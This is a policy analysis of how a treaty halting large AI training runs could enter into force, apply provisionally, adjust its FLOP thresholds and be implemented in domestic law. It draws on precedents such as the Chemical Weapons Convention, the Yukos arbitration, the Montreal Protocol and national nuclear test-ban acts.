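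This draft's ban on large training runs would start at entry into force, but developers could keep using bigger models they had already trained and could train them further by up to 10²³ FLOP. They would therefore gain by finishing as many large runs as possible beforehand, and slow ratification would give them more time to do so. A dormant treaty would create a similar rush if developers could predict when it would be triggered.

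*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is another version of MIRI's text, published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of the institute's leaders. It replaces the two-country council with a fifteen-member one. Five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, on the argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty would probably have failed from the start without those five as central partners. The history doesn't support this, because the treaty entered into force in March 1970, 20 months after it opened for signature, and France and China joined only in 1992. It needed ratification only by the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and any forty other states.

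### A clause that lists only the United States and China

Listing both countries solves the problem in Miotti's clause, since neither would have to stop before the other was also bound. The United States and Russia have long handled arms treaties this way, by exchanging ratifications at a single meeting. New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, entered into force on 5 February 2011, when the two foreign ministers exchanged the documents in Munich.

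A treaty that needs only two states to ratify it can still fail to enter into force. The United States and Russia signed START II, which would have cut their nuclear arsenals further, in January 1993. The US Senate approved it three years later. Russia's parliament did so only in April 2000, on condition that the Senate also approve related agreements on missile defence. The Senate never did, so the treaty never entered into force. The dispute over American chip exports could hold up a halt treaty in the same way.

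The figure of 64 per cent for two states is a poor guide to this case, because China's decision would depend heavily on the American one. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States had a 30 per cent chance of ratifying in a given year, and that China had a 90 per cent chance if it did and a 5 per cent chance if it did not. Both would ratify in 27 per cent of cases. Multiplying each country's overall chance, as if the decisions were independent, would give only 9 per cent. Entry into force would then depend mainly on whether the treaty could win 67 votes in the Senate, where the test ban treaty won 48.

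Other countries should be free to join without their ratification being required for entry into force, as France and China were under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The drafters could also apply the two-country condition only to the halt duty and let any few states bring the rest of the treaty into force. That would set up the institutions sooner, but they would have little to inspect until the two largest AI powers joined. If those two are willing to ratify at all, a treaty in force that required both to ratify gives each the same protection and gives inspectors something to inspect.

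But this protection ends once the treaty is in force. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not lapse merely because its membership later falls below the number that brought it into force. If China withdrew from a treaty with only the United States, the treaty would end. But if Britain and Japan had also joined, the United States would still owe them the halt until its own withdrawal took effect, twelve months after notice under Scher and colleagues' draft. Drafters who want the halt to bind both rivals or neither would have to say so in the withdrawal clause as well.

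## Duties that bind before a treaty enters into force

Months or years can pass between a government's signature and its ratification, and developers could start many training runs in that time. Two articles of the United Nations' Vienna Convention cover this interval. Article 18 applies automatically to every signatory but forbids very little. Article 25 lets states apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. Provisional application can bind states to almost everything the treaty requires, but only if they agree to it.

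### What a signature forbids

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The duty lasts until the state makes clear that it will not join. A state that has ratified owes the same duty while it waits for the treaty to enter into force, unless the wait becomes unduly long. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty is still not in force after thirty years, so states that have ratified it could argue that Article 18 no longer applies to them. A state that has only signed it would have to announce that it was not joining to end its duty.

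Suppose the United States and China signed MIRI's draft, and the following week an American company began a training run of a hundred times the draft's FLOP limit. Article 18 would probably not forbid it. The duty covers only acts of the state, which would include a government laboratory's run but not a private company's. The run would also have to defeat the treaty's purpose, which takes much more than making the treaty less effective. That would be hard to argue about one more model, because MIRI's draft would spare models trained before entry into force.

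The argument is weaker still for a conditional AI safety treaty, because its own text would allow training to continue until the trigger.

In the textbook breach of Article 18, a state promises to hand over an object and destroys it before the handover. The closest equivalent here would be training the uncontrollable system that the treaty exists to prevent, since no later halt could undo that. But nobody can say in advance which training run will produce such a system. Article 18 is more useful for protecting verification. If a government moved chips to hidden sites after signing, the register it later gave inspectors would be false from the start, and the government could not blame a company.

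### How provisional application works

Article 25 allows states to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states otherwise agree. The fullest account of the rules is the *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The Guide is not binding but describes existing law and practice.

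States can agree to provisional application in the treaty itself, in a separate treaty, or through a resolution of an international organisation or conference. A state can also declare that it will apply a treaty provisionally, but the others must expressly accept the declaration. Provisional application can begin on signature, on a fixed date, when a state gives notice, or when an international organisation so decides. Drafters could therefore make provisional application itself dormant. States would agree at signature that the halt clause would apply provisionally from the day of the trigger finding, even if some legislatures had not yet approved the treaty.

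According to the International Law Commission, a provisionally applied treaty is binding unless the states agree otherwise, and a state that breaks it is responsible to the others under international law. A state cannot use its domestic law as an excuse unless its consent plainly violated a fundamental domestic rule about who may give consent, or the states agreed in advance to limit provisional application to what their own laws allow.

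A state can end provisional application simply by telling the other states that it does not intend to join the treaty. The Vienna Convention requires twelve months' notice to leave some treaties that have no withdrawal clause, but the International Law Commission chose not to extend that rule to provisional application. Unless the states have agreed on a notice period, provisional application can therefore end as soon as the others receive the notice. The Commission also accepts that a state may stop applying a treaty provisionally while still planning to ratify it.

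### Syria in 2013

On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, an area of Damascus. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention takes effect for a new member thirty days after it joins, and Syria offered to apply it provisionally in the meantime. The dates below come from *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), a decision by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, and from later OPCW progress reports.

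| Date in 2013 | Event | Days since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Syria tells the UN that it intends to apply the convention provisionally | 22 |
| 14 September | Syria joins and declares provisional application | 24 |
| 19 September | Syria discloses its weapons and facilities | 29 |
| 27 September | The OPCW's Executive Council sets deadlines for destruction and inspection | 37 |
| 1 October | The first inspectors arrive | 41 |
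| 6 October | Syria begins to destroy munitions and equipment | 46 |
| 14 October | The convention enters into force for Syria | 54 |

The Executive Council's decision gave inspectors an "immediate and unfettered right to inspect any and all sites" in Syria. They could also visit sites that other member states identified, unless the OPCW's head thought a visit unwarranted. The first team of nineteen checked Syria's disclosures, planned inspections and watched Syrian officials disable production equipment. By the end of their first ten days they had inspected only three sites, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *OPCW-UN press release [update] on the advance team in Syria*. By 22 October, eight days after entry into force, they had inspected 37 of the 41 facilities that Syria had listed, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2013).

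Provisional application therefore gave inspectors about two weeks on the ground before the convention entered into force for Syria. That early start probably explains much of the pace of their later work. The UN Security Council had also endorsed the OPCW's decision on the day it was made and required Syria to cooperate, so the inspectors did not depend on provisional application alone.

The legal basis for Syria's provisional application of the Chemical Weapons Convention was improvised. The Convention has no clause on provisional application, and its negotiators never discussed one. The OPCW passed Syria's declaration to the member states and none objected, although the International Law Commission's later Guide holds that silence is not acceptance. The Executive Council then treated provisional application as effective and added that its decision set no precedent.

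Syria's case is relevant to a training halt because it shows that a government can let inspectors in within weeks if it badly wants to avoid something worse and the inspectorate already exists. The OPCW had trained inspectors and a treaty that had been in force since 1997. But the inspectors were mostly checking Syria's own list, which was incomplete, and the OPCW's investigators later found that Syria's air force had used sarin again in 2017. Under a training halt, a state could hide a data centre in the same way.

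### Russia and the Yukos shareholders

Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, on 17 December 1994. The government sent it to the Duma, the lower house of parliament, in August 1996, but the Duma never approved it, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Revival of the Yukos Awards Against Russia* (2020). Article 45 still committed each signatory to apply the treaty provisionally, as far as this was "not inconsistent with its constitution, laws or regulations".

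Between 2003 and 2006, the Russian authorities bankrupted Yukos, then the country's largest oil company, with huge fines for alleged tax arrears, according to *Final verdict in the 'Yukos case'* (2025) by the Warsaw think tank OSW. The company's majority shareholders took Russia to arbitration under the treaty. Russia replied that its laws did not allow arbitrators to decide such a dispute and that only the Duma could have agreed to arbitration.

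Voon and Mitchell (2018) explain in *Ending International Investment Agreements* that the case turned on how to read the limiting clause. Russia wanted the arbitrators to compare each article of the treaty with Russian law, but they asked only whether Russian law allowed provisional application of treaties in general. It did, and the government had told the Duma so when it submitted the treaty. The arbitrators ruled against Russia on this point in 2009 and in July 2014 awarded the shareholders more than $50 billion, the largest known award in an investment treaty case. In April 2016 the District Court in The Hague, where the arbitration had its legal seat, accepted Russia's reading and set the award aside.

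The Hague Court of Appeal reinstated the award on 18 February 2020. It asked whether Russian law prohibited the provisional application of such a clause, rather than whether Russian law already provided for this kind of arbitration, and found no prohibition. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld that conclusion on 5 November 2021 but referred to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal Russia's claim that the shareholders had committed fraud in the arbitration, according to De Brauw (2021), a law firm involved in the case. The Amsterdam court rejected the claim in February 2024. On 17 October 2025 the Supreme Court dismissed Russia's last appeal, calling this "a definitive end" to the litigation, AP (2025) reported. The debt now exceeds $65 billion with interest. In March 2026 an English court allowed the shareholders to enforce the awards there, according to *Yukos arbitration award against Russia* (2026),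 published by 4 Stone Buildings, the chambers of two of the shareholders' barristers.

So a signature can create obligations worth tens of billions of dollars, even if parliament never approves the treaty. But the courts took more than a decade after the award to settle whether this signature had done so, and the shareholders are still trying to collect. Compensation also suits an oil company better than a training halt, because an award made years later would not undo a dangerous run that a government had let go ahead. It is also unclear who would bring the claim. Investors could sue Russia because the treaty gave them that right, but a halt treaty would normally leave enforcement to other governments, which might be conducting large training runs of their own.

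A limiting clause like Article 45 would be especially damaging in a halt treaty. If American law gave no official the power to stop a company's training run, the United States could argue that the halt was inconsistent with its laws and therefore did not apply. Drafters would do better to list the articles that apply provisionally and leave out any general exception for domestic law.

### Why legislatures object

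Legislatures usually have to approve important treaties because treaties can change the law, cost money and constrain later governments. If a government can bind the country by signing, the commitments begin before the legislature has voted. Russia argued in the Yukos case that the limiting clause existed to protect the Duma from being bypassed in this way. The International Law Commission says that provisional application is not a way to bypass domestic procedures, and accepts that some states' laws may not allow it. Some free trade agreements therefore permit provisional application only where a country's constitution does.

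In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must approve a treaty. In September 2013, the Obama administration signed the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports and lets states apply its main export rules provisionally. Bob Corker, the senior Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, told the president that implementing it before the Senate consented, provisionally or otherwise, would be unconstitutional. But the United States had already applied a 1994 agreement on deep-seabed mining provisionally for four years. It stopped in November 1998 because the agreement set a deadline for provisional application, and the Senate had still not voted.

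The European Parliament also wants to vote before a treaty is applied provisionally. The European Union and the United Kingdom finished negotiating their trade agreement on Christmas Eve 2020, a week before the old rules expired, and applied it provisionally from 1 January 2021. They later extended the provisional period to the end of April because Parliament needed more time to examine the text. Parliament approved the agreement that month but did not want applying it before the vote to become a precedent. If legislators resisted provisional application of a trade agreement that most of them supported, they would probably resist it more strongly for a treaty that could shut down some of their country's most valuable companies.

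### What provisional application could do for a halt

Provisional application could cover the gap between signature and ratification. It would be safest for the parts of a halt treaty that have to work before the trigger is reached. The International Law Commission notes that monitoring bodies can operate while a treaty applies provisionally. If the United States and China applied the chip register and inspections from the day they signed, inspectors could start work before ratification. The halt clause could also apply provisionally, starting with the finding that the trigger has been reached. The industrialised countries that created an oil-sharing system in 1974 applied their agreement provisionally before it entered into force.

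Signing a treaty would not give officials the authority under domestic law to give orders to developers. If an American president stopped a training run on the basis of a signature alone, the developer would sue and the Senate would raise the same objection Senator Corker did.

The other weakness is that a state can leave quickly. Under the default rule, either government could give notice on the day of the trigger and let its companies carry on training, while a full party to Scher and colleagues' draft would have to wait out its notice period. A treaty can change this default, as the Energy Charter Treaty did by requiring sixty days' notice and then protecting existing investments for another twenty years. Russia gave notice in August 2009 but remained open to claims over investments made before that October.

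Sixty days' notice might be enough for inspectors to find out what a departing state was doing, but not for other states to do much about it. A year's notice would give them more time, but would also make provisional application more like ratification, and so harder for legislators to accept. An end date like the one in the seabed agreement might help, because the treaty would lapse after a few years unless the legislature approved it.

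## Changing the threshold later without a new ratification

A state that ratifies a halt years in advance also accepts its threshold years in advance. If the threshold is measured in FLOP, it allows steadily more capable models as training methods improve. The rate depends on r, the factor by which the computation needed for a given ability falls each year. After n years, an unchanged threshold allows models that would have needed rⁿ times as much computation when states agreed to it.

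### How fast a fixed limit goes out of date

The most widely used value for r is about 3. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a study by the research organisation Epoch AI, found that the computation needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of five to fourteen months. That interval corresponds to a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year. But the data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

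Newer estimates, which try to include the later stages, are mostly higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 and got 16× or 60× per year, depending on how it combined the results for different levels of ability. It forecast about 20× for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 200×. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10×, with an interval of 2× to 50×, and notes that published estimates run from 1.1× to 300×. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pooled four estimates into a rate equivalent to about 2.5×, but it focused mainly on the cost of running models rather than training them.

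| Yearly factor (r) | Gap after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| 3 | 3× | 27× | 243× |
| 10 | 10× | 1,000× | 100,000× |
| 20 | 20× | 8,000× | 3.2 million× |

The estimates vary so much because the data are poor. Developers often keep their training computation secret, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so researchers draw trend lines through a handful of models.

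A dormant trigger based on the size of a run would also be met late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in the computation used for the largest runs at about fivefold a year. At that rate, developers would reach a trigger set at a hundred times today's largest run in just under three years. But if methods also improved threefold a year, developers would reach the ability the trigger was meant to represent after about 20 months, and at tenfold a year after about 14.

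A cap on the size of training runs might slow progress once it took effect, because some new methods help more in larger runs and some small models improve by learning from the outputs of bigger ones. The research restrictions in MIRI's draft would slow it further. Neither the cap nor the restrictions would apply while the obligation was dormant, so progress would continue at its full rate until the trigger, and the threshold would go out of date faster.

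Lowering the threshold helps only for a time. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that if methods keep improving, a single consumer graphics chip might eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, which would make any limit on computation unenforceable. He adds that developers can get more out of a finished model by running it longer on each problem, which a training limit does not restrict.

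### Opt-out amendments

Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment normally binds only the parties that accept it. This works badly for technical rules. For example, governments adopted six amendments to the 1960 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) between 1966 and 1973, but none gained enough acceptances to enter into force.

The 1974 version of SOLAS therefore relies on the opt-out amendment (also called tacit acceptance), a treaty change that binds every party that does not object by a deadline. A change to most of its technical rules takes effect unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do. A government that objects is not bound, even if the change takes effect for others. The objection period is normally two years, though governments can shorten it to one,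 and the change takes effect six months after the period ends. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments adopted a security code for ships and ports on 12 December 2002, and it entered into force on 1 July 2004, close to the fastest the procedure normally allowed.

The International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's (WHO) rules on reporting and containing outbreaks, work in a similar way. Member states amended them on 1 June 2024, partly to create a new "pandemic emergency" alert. Governments had ten months from the formal notice to reject the changes, which entered into force on 19 September 2025. The United States rejected them on 18 July 2025, the day before the deadline, because they would have bound it even after it left the WHO. Argentina, Israel and Italy also rejected them. Austria objected to give its parliament time to vote, so a legislature can still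 have a say under an opt-out procedure if the government is willing to wait for it.

Opt-outs can also leave states on different timetables. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia had rejected an earlier amendment that shortened the deadlines, so they kept the old deadline and had until March 2026 to reject the 2024 changes.

An opt-out procedure would be a poor way to change the FLOP limit. If the United States rejected a lower limit, China would have little reason to accept it, and if China did accept, the two would be bound by different limits. SOLAS can tolerate a few objectors because one country's unsafe ships do not give it a decisive advantage. The procedure would work better for a halt treaty's supporting details, such as the list of chips that owners must register.

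### Adjustment by vote

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its parties tighten the schedule for any chemical it already controls. They must try to reach consensus first. If they fail, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. Six months after formal notice, the adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it. A government that cannot accept it has to leave the protocol, which takes a year. The parties have adopted every adjustment so far by consensus.

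At a meeting in London on 29 June 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol replaced a planned halving of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) with a complete phase-out by 2000 in industrialised countries. They did this through an adjustment, which needed no new ratification and entered into force on 7 March 1991. At the same meeting they added new chemicals to the protocol, which required an ordinary amendment and new ratifications. That amendment entered into force on 10 August 1992, 17 months after the adjustment. In November 1992 the parties used another adjustment to bring the CFC deadline forward to 1996.

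The London case is the best precedent for lowering a FLOP limit, because the parties changed a number quickly and none could opt out. But governments already knew that the protocol was moving towards eliminating CFCs, and manufacturers were developing substitutes. AI developers have no comparable substitute for a large training run. The domestic effect of such a change can also be uncertain. In 2006, a US appeals court ruled that another kind of decision by the protocol's parties was not enforceable law in the United States.

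### Technical changes to annexes

In March 2018 a former Russian spy and his daughter were poisoned in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent. The Chemical Weapons Convention already banned using any toxic chemical as a weapon, but its lists of chemicals subject to declaration and inspection did not include Novichok agents. The lists are in an annex, and the parties can make administrative or technical changes to it without ratification.

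The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an addition on 16 October 2018, and the Executive Council recommended it on 14 January 2019. A recommended change is approved automatically unless a party objects within 90 days. Russia, which had proposed its own list, objected, so the decision went to the annual conference of all parties. The conference approved both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, and the changes entered into force on 7 June 2020, 600 days after the first proposal. Without the objection, the first change could have been in force by about October 2019.

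A single objector can delay a technical change but can't block it, because the conference can decide by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails. The convention's drafters excluded some subjects from this procedure, including the rules for challenge inspections, which one state can demand on another's territory. A halt treaty could protect its own inspection rules in the same way.

The table compares the delays with how quickly a FLOP limit goes out of date. The last column assumes the limit was right on the day governments adopted the change.

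| Procedure and example | Adoption to entry into force | What an objecting state can do | Gap by then, if r is 3 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out: SOLAS security code | 19 months | Stay outside the change | 5× or 36× |
| Opt-out: health regulations | 16 months | Stay outside the change | 4× or 20× |
| Adjustment: Montreal Protocol, 1990 | 8 months | Withdraw from the protocol | 2× or 5× |
| Annex change: nerve agents | 6 months | Force a conference decision | 2× or 3× |

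Preparation adds to these times. Montreal Protocol parties must receive a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting, and the nerve-agent change took more than a year to go from proposal to adoption.

### What the AI drafts allow

MIRI's draft treaty would allow much faster changes. Its technical body could change definitions and methods, subject to a veto by any member of the Executive Council, whose initial members would be the United States and China. If inaction posed a security risk, the body's Director-General could change the FLOP thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The technical body would also test models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to see whether smaller runs were becoming more dangerous.

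The veto is the weak point. Scher and colleagues present the consensus requirement as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits, but it makes an outdated limit just as hard to change. A government whose companies were about to benefit from a loose threshold could wait 30 days. The draft could make tightening easier than loosening, for example by letting an emergency reduction stand unless both countries rejected it. The country behind in the race might then support reductions mainly to hold back the leader, so the leader would probably want a time limit on them.

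Other members would have much less say. Amendments to the main text would take effect for everyone once the Council agreed, and the remaining parties could only send recommendations. They could not opt out, and leaving would mean accepting the draft's strict withdrawal terms. A parliament in India or France would in effect ratify whatever Washington and Beijing later agreed. The Montreal Protocol's double majority would protect smaller countries far more, but would also make a quick decision harder.

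Scholefield and colleagues would let the AI Safety Institutes set the compute threshold and the method of calculating it, but they do not say how often the institutes should revise the threshold or what happens if one of them objects. Among the proposals they review, Miotti's treaty would have members meet at least once a year to reconsider it, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. An outdated threshold in the conditional treaty would do harm before any pause, because a dangerous model below it would escape the audits that could lead to one.

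### Relaxing a limit

States also need a way to raise a limit when training becomes safer, or they may hesitate to accept the limit at all. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers what should justify relaxing a cap on training computation. He examined earlier arms control and environmental agreements and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most only set out how a dissatisfied state could leave.

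Finke recommends that the agreement last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The parties would have to agree to the conditions, because he expects governments to resist handing the decision to experts who might weigh the risks differently. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

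Because an extension needs agreement, a government that wanted the limit gone could refuse to agree and let the five years run out. To reduce this problem, Finke suggests that the parties could name a smaller group whose consent would be enough. He would also allow withdrawal at four months' notice, so that members could respond if an outsider started to catch up. He bases that period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, whereas MIRI's draft requires a year's notice.

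Finke acknowledges that a computation limit does not stop AI from improving. Even if the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 3 each year, a limit left unchanged for his five-year term would by the end allow models that would have needed 243 times as much computation at the start. The limit would become substantially looser without any decision by the parties.

### How much a parliament can agree to in advance

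Legislators who ratify a revision procedure consent to later changes made under it, but only to those they could reasonably foresee. Lowering a FLOP limit changes who is regulated as well as how strictly. A ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP affects a fairly small number of developers. But sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can complete a run of 10²² FLOP in about a week, so a ban at that level would reach university laboratories and small companies. A legislator who voted to restrain a few large firms would not necessarily have agreed to that.

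One option is to write a yearly reduction of the threshold into the treaty, so that parliaments approve the schedule along with the first number. The right rate is hard to choose, however. If the schedule divided the threshold by 3 each year when it should have divided it by 10, the threshold would be 37 times too high after three years, and the reverse mistake would leave it 37 times too low. The treaty would still need a body with the power to correct the schedule.

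A better compromise would combine a Montreal-style vote with a floor. States could adjust the limit by vote anywhere between, say, 10²⁵ and 10²³ FLOP, but would need new ratifications to go lower. Governments would have to go back to their parliaments after a little over four years if methods became three times as efficient each year, or after two years if the gain were tenfold.

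## Passing the domestic law in advance

The treaty will bind governments, but companies carry out most large training runs. A government obliged to halt training will therefore need a domestic law it can enforce against developers. Legislatures can pass that law years before any trigger is reached. Australia, the United Kingdom and Canada did so in 1998 for the nuclear test ban, and much of that legislation has never taken effect.

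### When a treaty is law by itself

In monist countries, including France, the Netherlands and many others, a treaty becomes part of domestic law once the state has ratified and published it, and it can override an ordinary statute. In dualist countries, including the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, ratification changes nothing in the domestic courts until parliament passes a statute. This rule stops ministers, who ratify treaties in these countries, from making law without parliament.

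The United States has a mixed system, in which the Constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land" but courts enforce a provision directly only if it is self-executing. Judges ask whether the text already contains a rule they can apply or only commits the government to further steps, a test the Supreme Court applied strictly in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The international rules on airline liability are self-executing because they set out when a carrier must pay an injured passenger. The Senate often settles the question by declaring a treaty non-self-executing when approving it.

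A halt clause would probably look more like Article I of the test ban, which appears as a schedule to the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998). Each state undertakes "to prohibit and prevent" nuclear explosions anywhere under its control. A judge who tried to enforce this wording against a company would have to work out who gives the order, how quickly the company must obey and what the punishment is for refusing. Courts in most countries may not invent crimes or penalties, even where treaties count as law. Closing a data centre also raises questions such as who may enter the building and how the owner can contest the order. Officials need money to carry out the closure, and in the United States only Congress can provide it. Even the Netherlands, which gives treaties an unusually high rank in its law, passed a statute in 1995 to carry out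 the Chemical Weapons Convention.

A government needs less legislation to stop its own laboratories than to stop private ones. An American president could probably order the armed forces to end their training runs without an act of Congress, but the order would not stop private developers.

### How the main parties would ratify

An American president can bind the country to an international agreement in three ways. The first is a treaty in the constitutional sense, which needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The second is to submit the agreement to both houses of Congress as an ordinary bill, which needs a simple majority, although opponents in the Senate can usually insist on 60 votes to end debate. Congress used this method to approve the 1972 agreement that froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers, and the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993, which passed the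 Senate 61 to 38, too few votes for a treaty. The third is for the president to sign alone, as Obama did with the Paris Agreement, but such an agreement cannot create a crime. Since 1961, federal law has also forbidden the executive to accept limits on American armaments without a treaty or an act of Congress, and a halt that covered military AI might count as such a limit.

Approving a dormant halt by ordinary bill takes fewer votes than the Senate route, and the same bill can contain the powers and penalties needed to implement it. The Senate route leaves the implementing statute for later, and the House of Representatives has to agree to it. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, days before it entered into force, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998. For those eighteen months, the United States owed the other members declarations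 about private chemical plants, but its officials had no power to require the information from the companies. The Commerce Department issued its rules for companies only at the end of 1999.

In the United Kingdom, a 2010 statute requires ministers to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and they can ratify it if neither house votes against it in that time. The period usually lasts five or six weeks, but a treaty laid just before the summer recess may have to wait until the autumn. If the House of Commons votes against the treaty, it blocks ratification for another 21 sitting days, and it can do this repeatedly. If only the House of Lords votes against it, ministers can still ratify after explaining their reasons. Parliament may therefore never vote on the treaty itself, but it would have to vote on the domestic statute, and British governments normally wait for that to pass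 before they ratify. Canada follows the same order. In testimony published by openparliament.ca (2019), a witness told a parliamentary committee that Canada would ratify the instrument under discussion only after the implementing bill became law.

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify important treaties. It has about 170 members and usually meets every two months. It can act very quickly if the leadership wants it to, as when it approved the Paris Agreement on the day China joined. But it has still not approved the nuclear test ban treaty, which the government sent it around 2000. China's constitution does not settle whether treaties are domestic law. For chemical weapons, the government issued domestic regulations in December 1995, more than a year before China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention.

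The Council, which represents the national governments, decides whether the European Union joins a treaty, usually with the European Parliament's consent. The treaty then binds the EU's institutions and its member states. If it also covers matters that the member states keep for themselves, such as national security, all 27 normally have to ratify it as well. Several national parliaments had still not approved the EU's trade agreement with Canada eight years after its signature in 2016. A halt that covered military laboratories could face the same delay. The EU can bind companies more quickly, because its regulations apply directly in every member state without national legislation, though prison sentences would still need national law.

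### Three laws for a treaty that is not in force

The Australian, British and Canadian statutes all make causing a nuclear explosion a crime punishable by life imprisonment. The United Kingdom passed its law 19 days before it ratified the test ban, and Canada 15 days before. The three laws differ in their commencement clauses, which set when each law takes effect.

Australia at first tied its entire test-ban law to the treaty's entry into force. Section 2 of the Australian Government's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Act 1998* let the government choose the starting day, but that day "must not be before the day on which the Treaty enters into force". None of the Act therefore took effect, including the clauses creating a national test-ban office. The head of the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO) did that office's work "on an informal basis", according to ASNO's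 *Scope of the annual report*.

The *Non-Proliferation Legislation Amendment Act 2003* replaced the clause in December 2003. It let the government start the ban, the test-ban office and the power to run monitoring stations whenever it chose. The rules for international inspections, and the powers to enter private land to build and maintain stations, still start only when the treaty enters into force for Australia. If the government has not started the other parts by that day, they start automatically.

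The Australian Government's register has a new version of the Act from 11 June 2004. That September, the head of ASNO submitted its *Annual Report* (2004) partly under section 71 of the Act, so the government had evidently brought into force at least some of the parts it could. The ban itself appears to be among them. In a document circulated by the United Nations (2004), Australia described the Act as making nuclear explosions a crime and implementing the treaty before it entered into force. The Australian Government now lists the whole Act as "in force", which is misleading because the inspection rules will not take effect until the treaty does.

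The British law has no formal link to the treaty's entry into force. Under section 15 of the *Nuclear Explosions (Prohibition and Inspections) Act 1998*, it comes into force "on such day as the Secretary of State may appoint by order". No minister has made that order, and none of the Act's operative provisions has ever applied. A minister could bring the ban into force tomorrow without a vote in Parliament, but nothing in the Act would oblige a minister to do so if the treaty entered into force.

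None of Canada's test-ban Act is in force either. The Government of Canada's text labels every section that way, including the one that names the Act and one that Parliament updated in 2002 to match a reform of the courts. The Act takes effect by cabinet order, and the cabinet has not made one. A 2008 Canadian law repeals statutes that have gone about ten years without such an order, unless either house of Parliament votes to keep them. The test-ban Act has not been repealed because legislators have repeatedly voted to keep it.

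Only Australia's inspection rules and its powers to enter private land for monitoring stations must by law wait for the treaty. The British and Canadian governments are free to act and have chosen to wait. Waiting has done little harm, because nobody in either country is planning a nuclear explosion. A minister facing AI developers would have much stronger reasons for delay, including pressure from companies and the fear of halting before other countries did. Under the British clause, such a minister could leave a halt law dormant after the trigger, which the Australian backstop would prevent.

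A clause of the British type can still work if the government wants it to. Parliament passed the Nuclear Material (Offences) Act in 1983 so that the United Kingdom could join the original convention on protecting nuclear material, but the Act stayed dormant for eight years. The UK Government's *Nuclear Material (Offences) Act 1983 (Commencement) Order 1991* (1991), made on 24 July 1991, brought the Act into force on 2 October, just before the convention began to bind the country. The 70-day wait was a choice, since the same order brought one power into effect immediately. Ministers didn't need a new vote in Parliament, though they had planned the date and nobody was in a hurry.

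Dormant laws also go out of date. Section 12 of the British test-ban Act would insert words into three military discipline statutes from the 1950s, which a 2006 Act has since replaced. The outdated references would do little harm, but a halt law that gave its powers to a since-abolished regulator would be much harder to use, and the government might not notice the problem until an emergency.

The three countries also turned the same treaty sentence into different crimes. Australia's law covers any nuclear explosion. Britain's excludes explosions in an armed conflict and lets a minister certify whether there was a conflict at the time. Canada's covers only explosions meant to improve nuclear weapons or develop new types. If states had the same freedom in writing their halt laws, one might cover all training above the threshold while another exempted research or defence work. Negotiators could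 reduce this risk by attaching a model statute to the treaty and asking each government to report where its own law differs.

### What existing AI laws allow

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. California's law on frontier developers took effect in January 2026, and New York's is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. China has regulated public generative AI services since August 2023. None of these laws expressly lets an authority stop a training run.

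| Law | Strongest measure against a developer | Express power to stop a training run | Role for an international finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Orders to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No | None, though an EU expert panel can raise an alert |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | None |
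| New York's RAISE Act | Penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | No | None |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | Orders to suspend a service | No | None |

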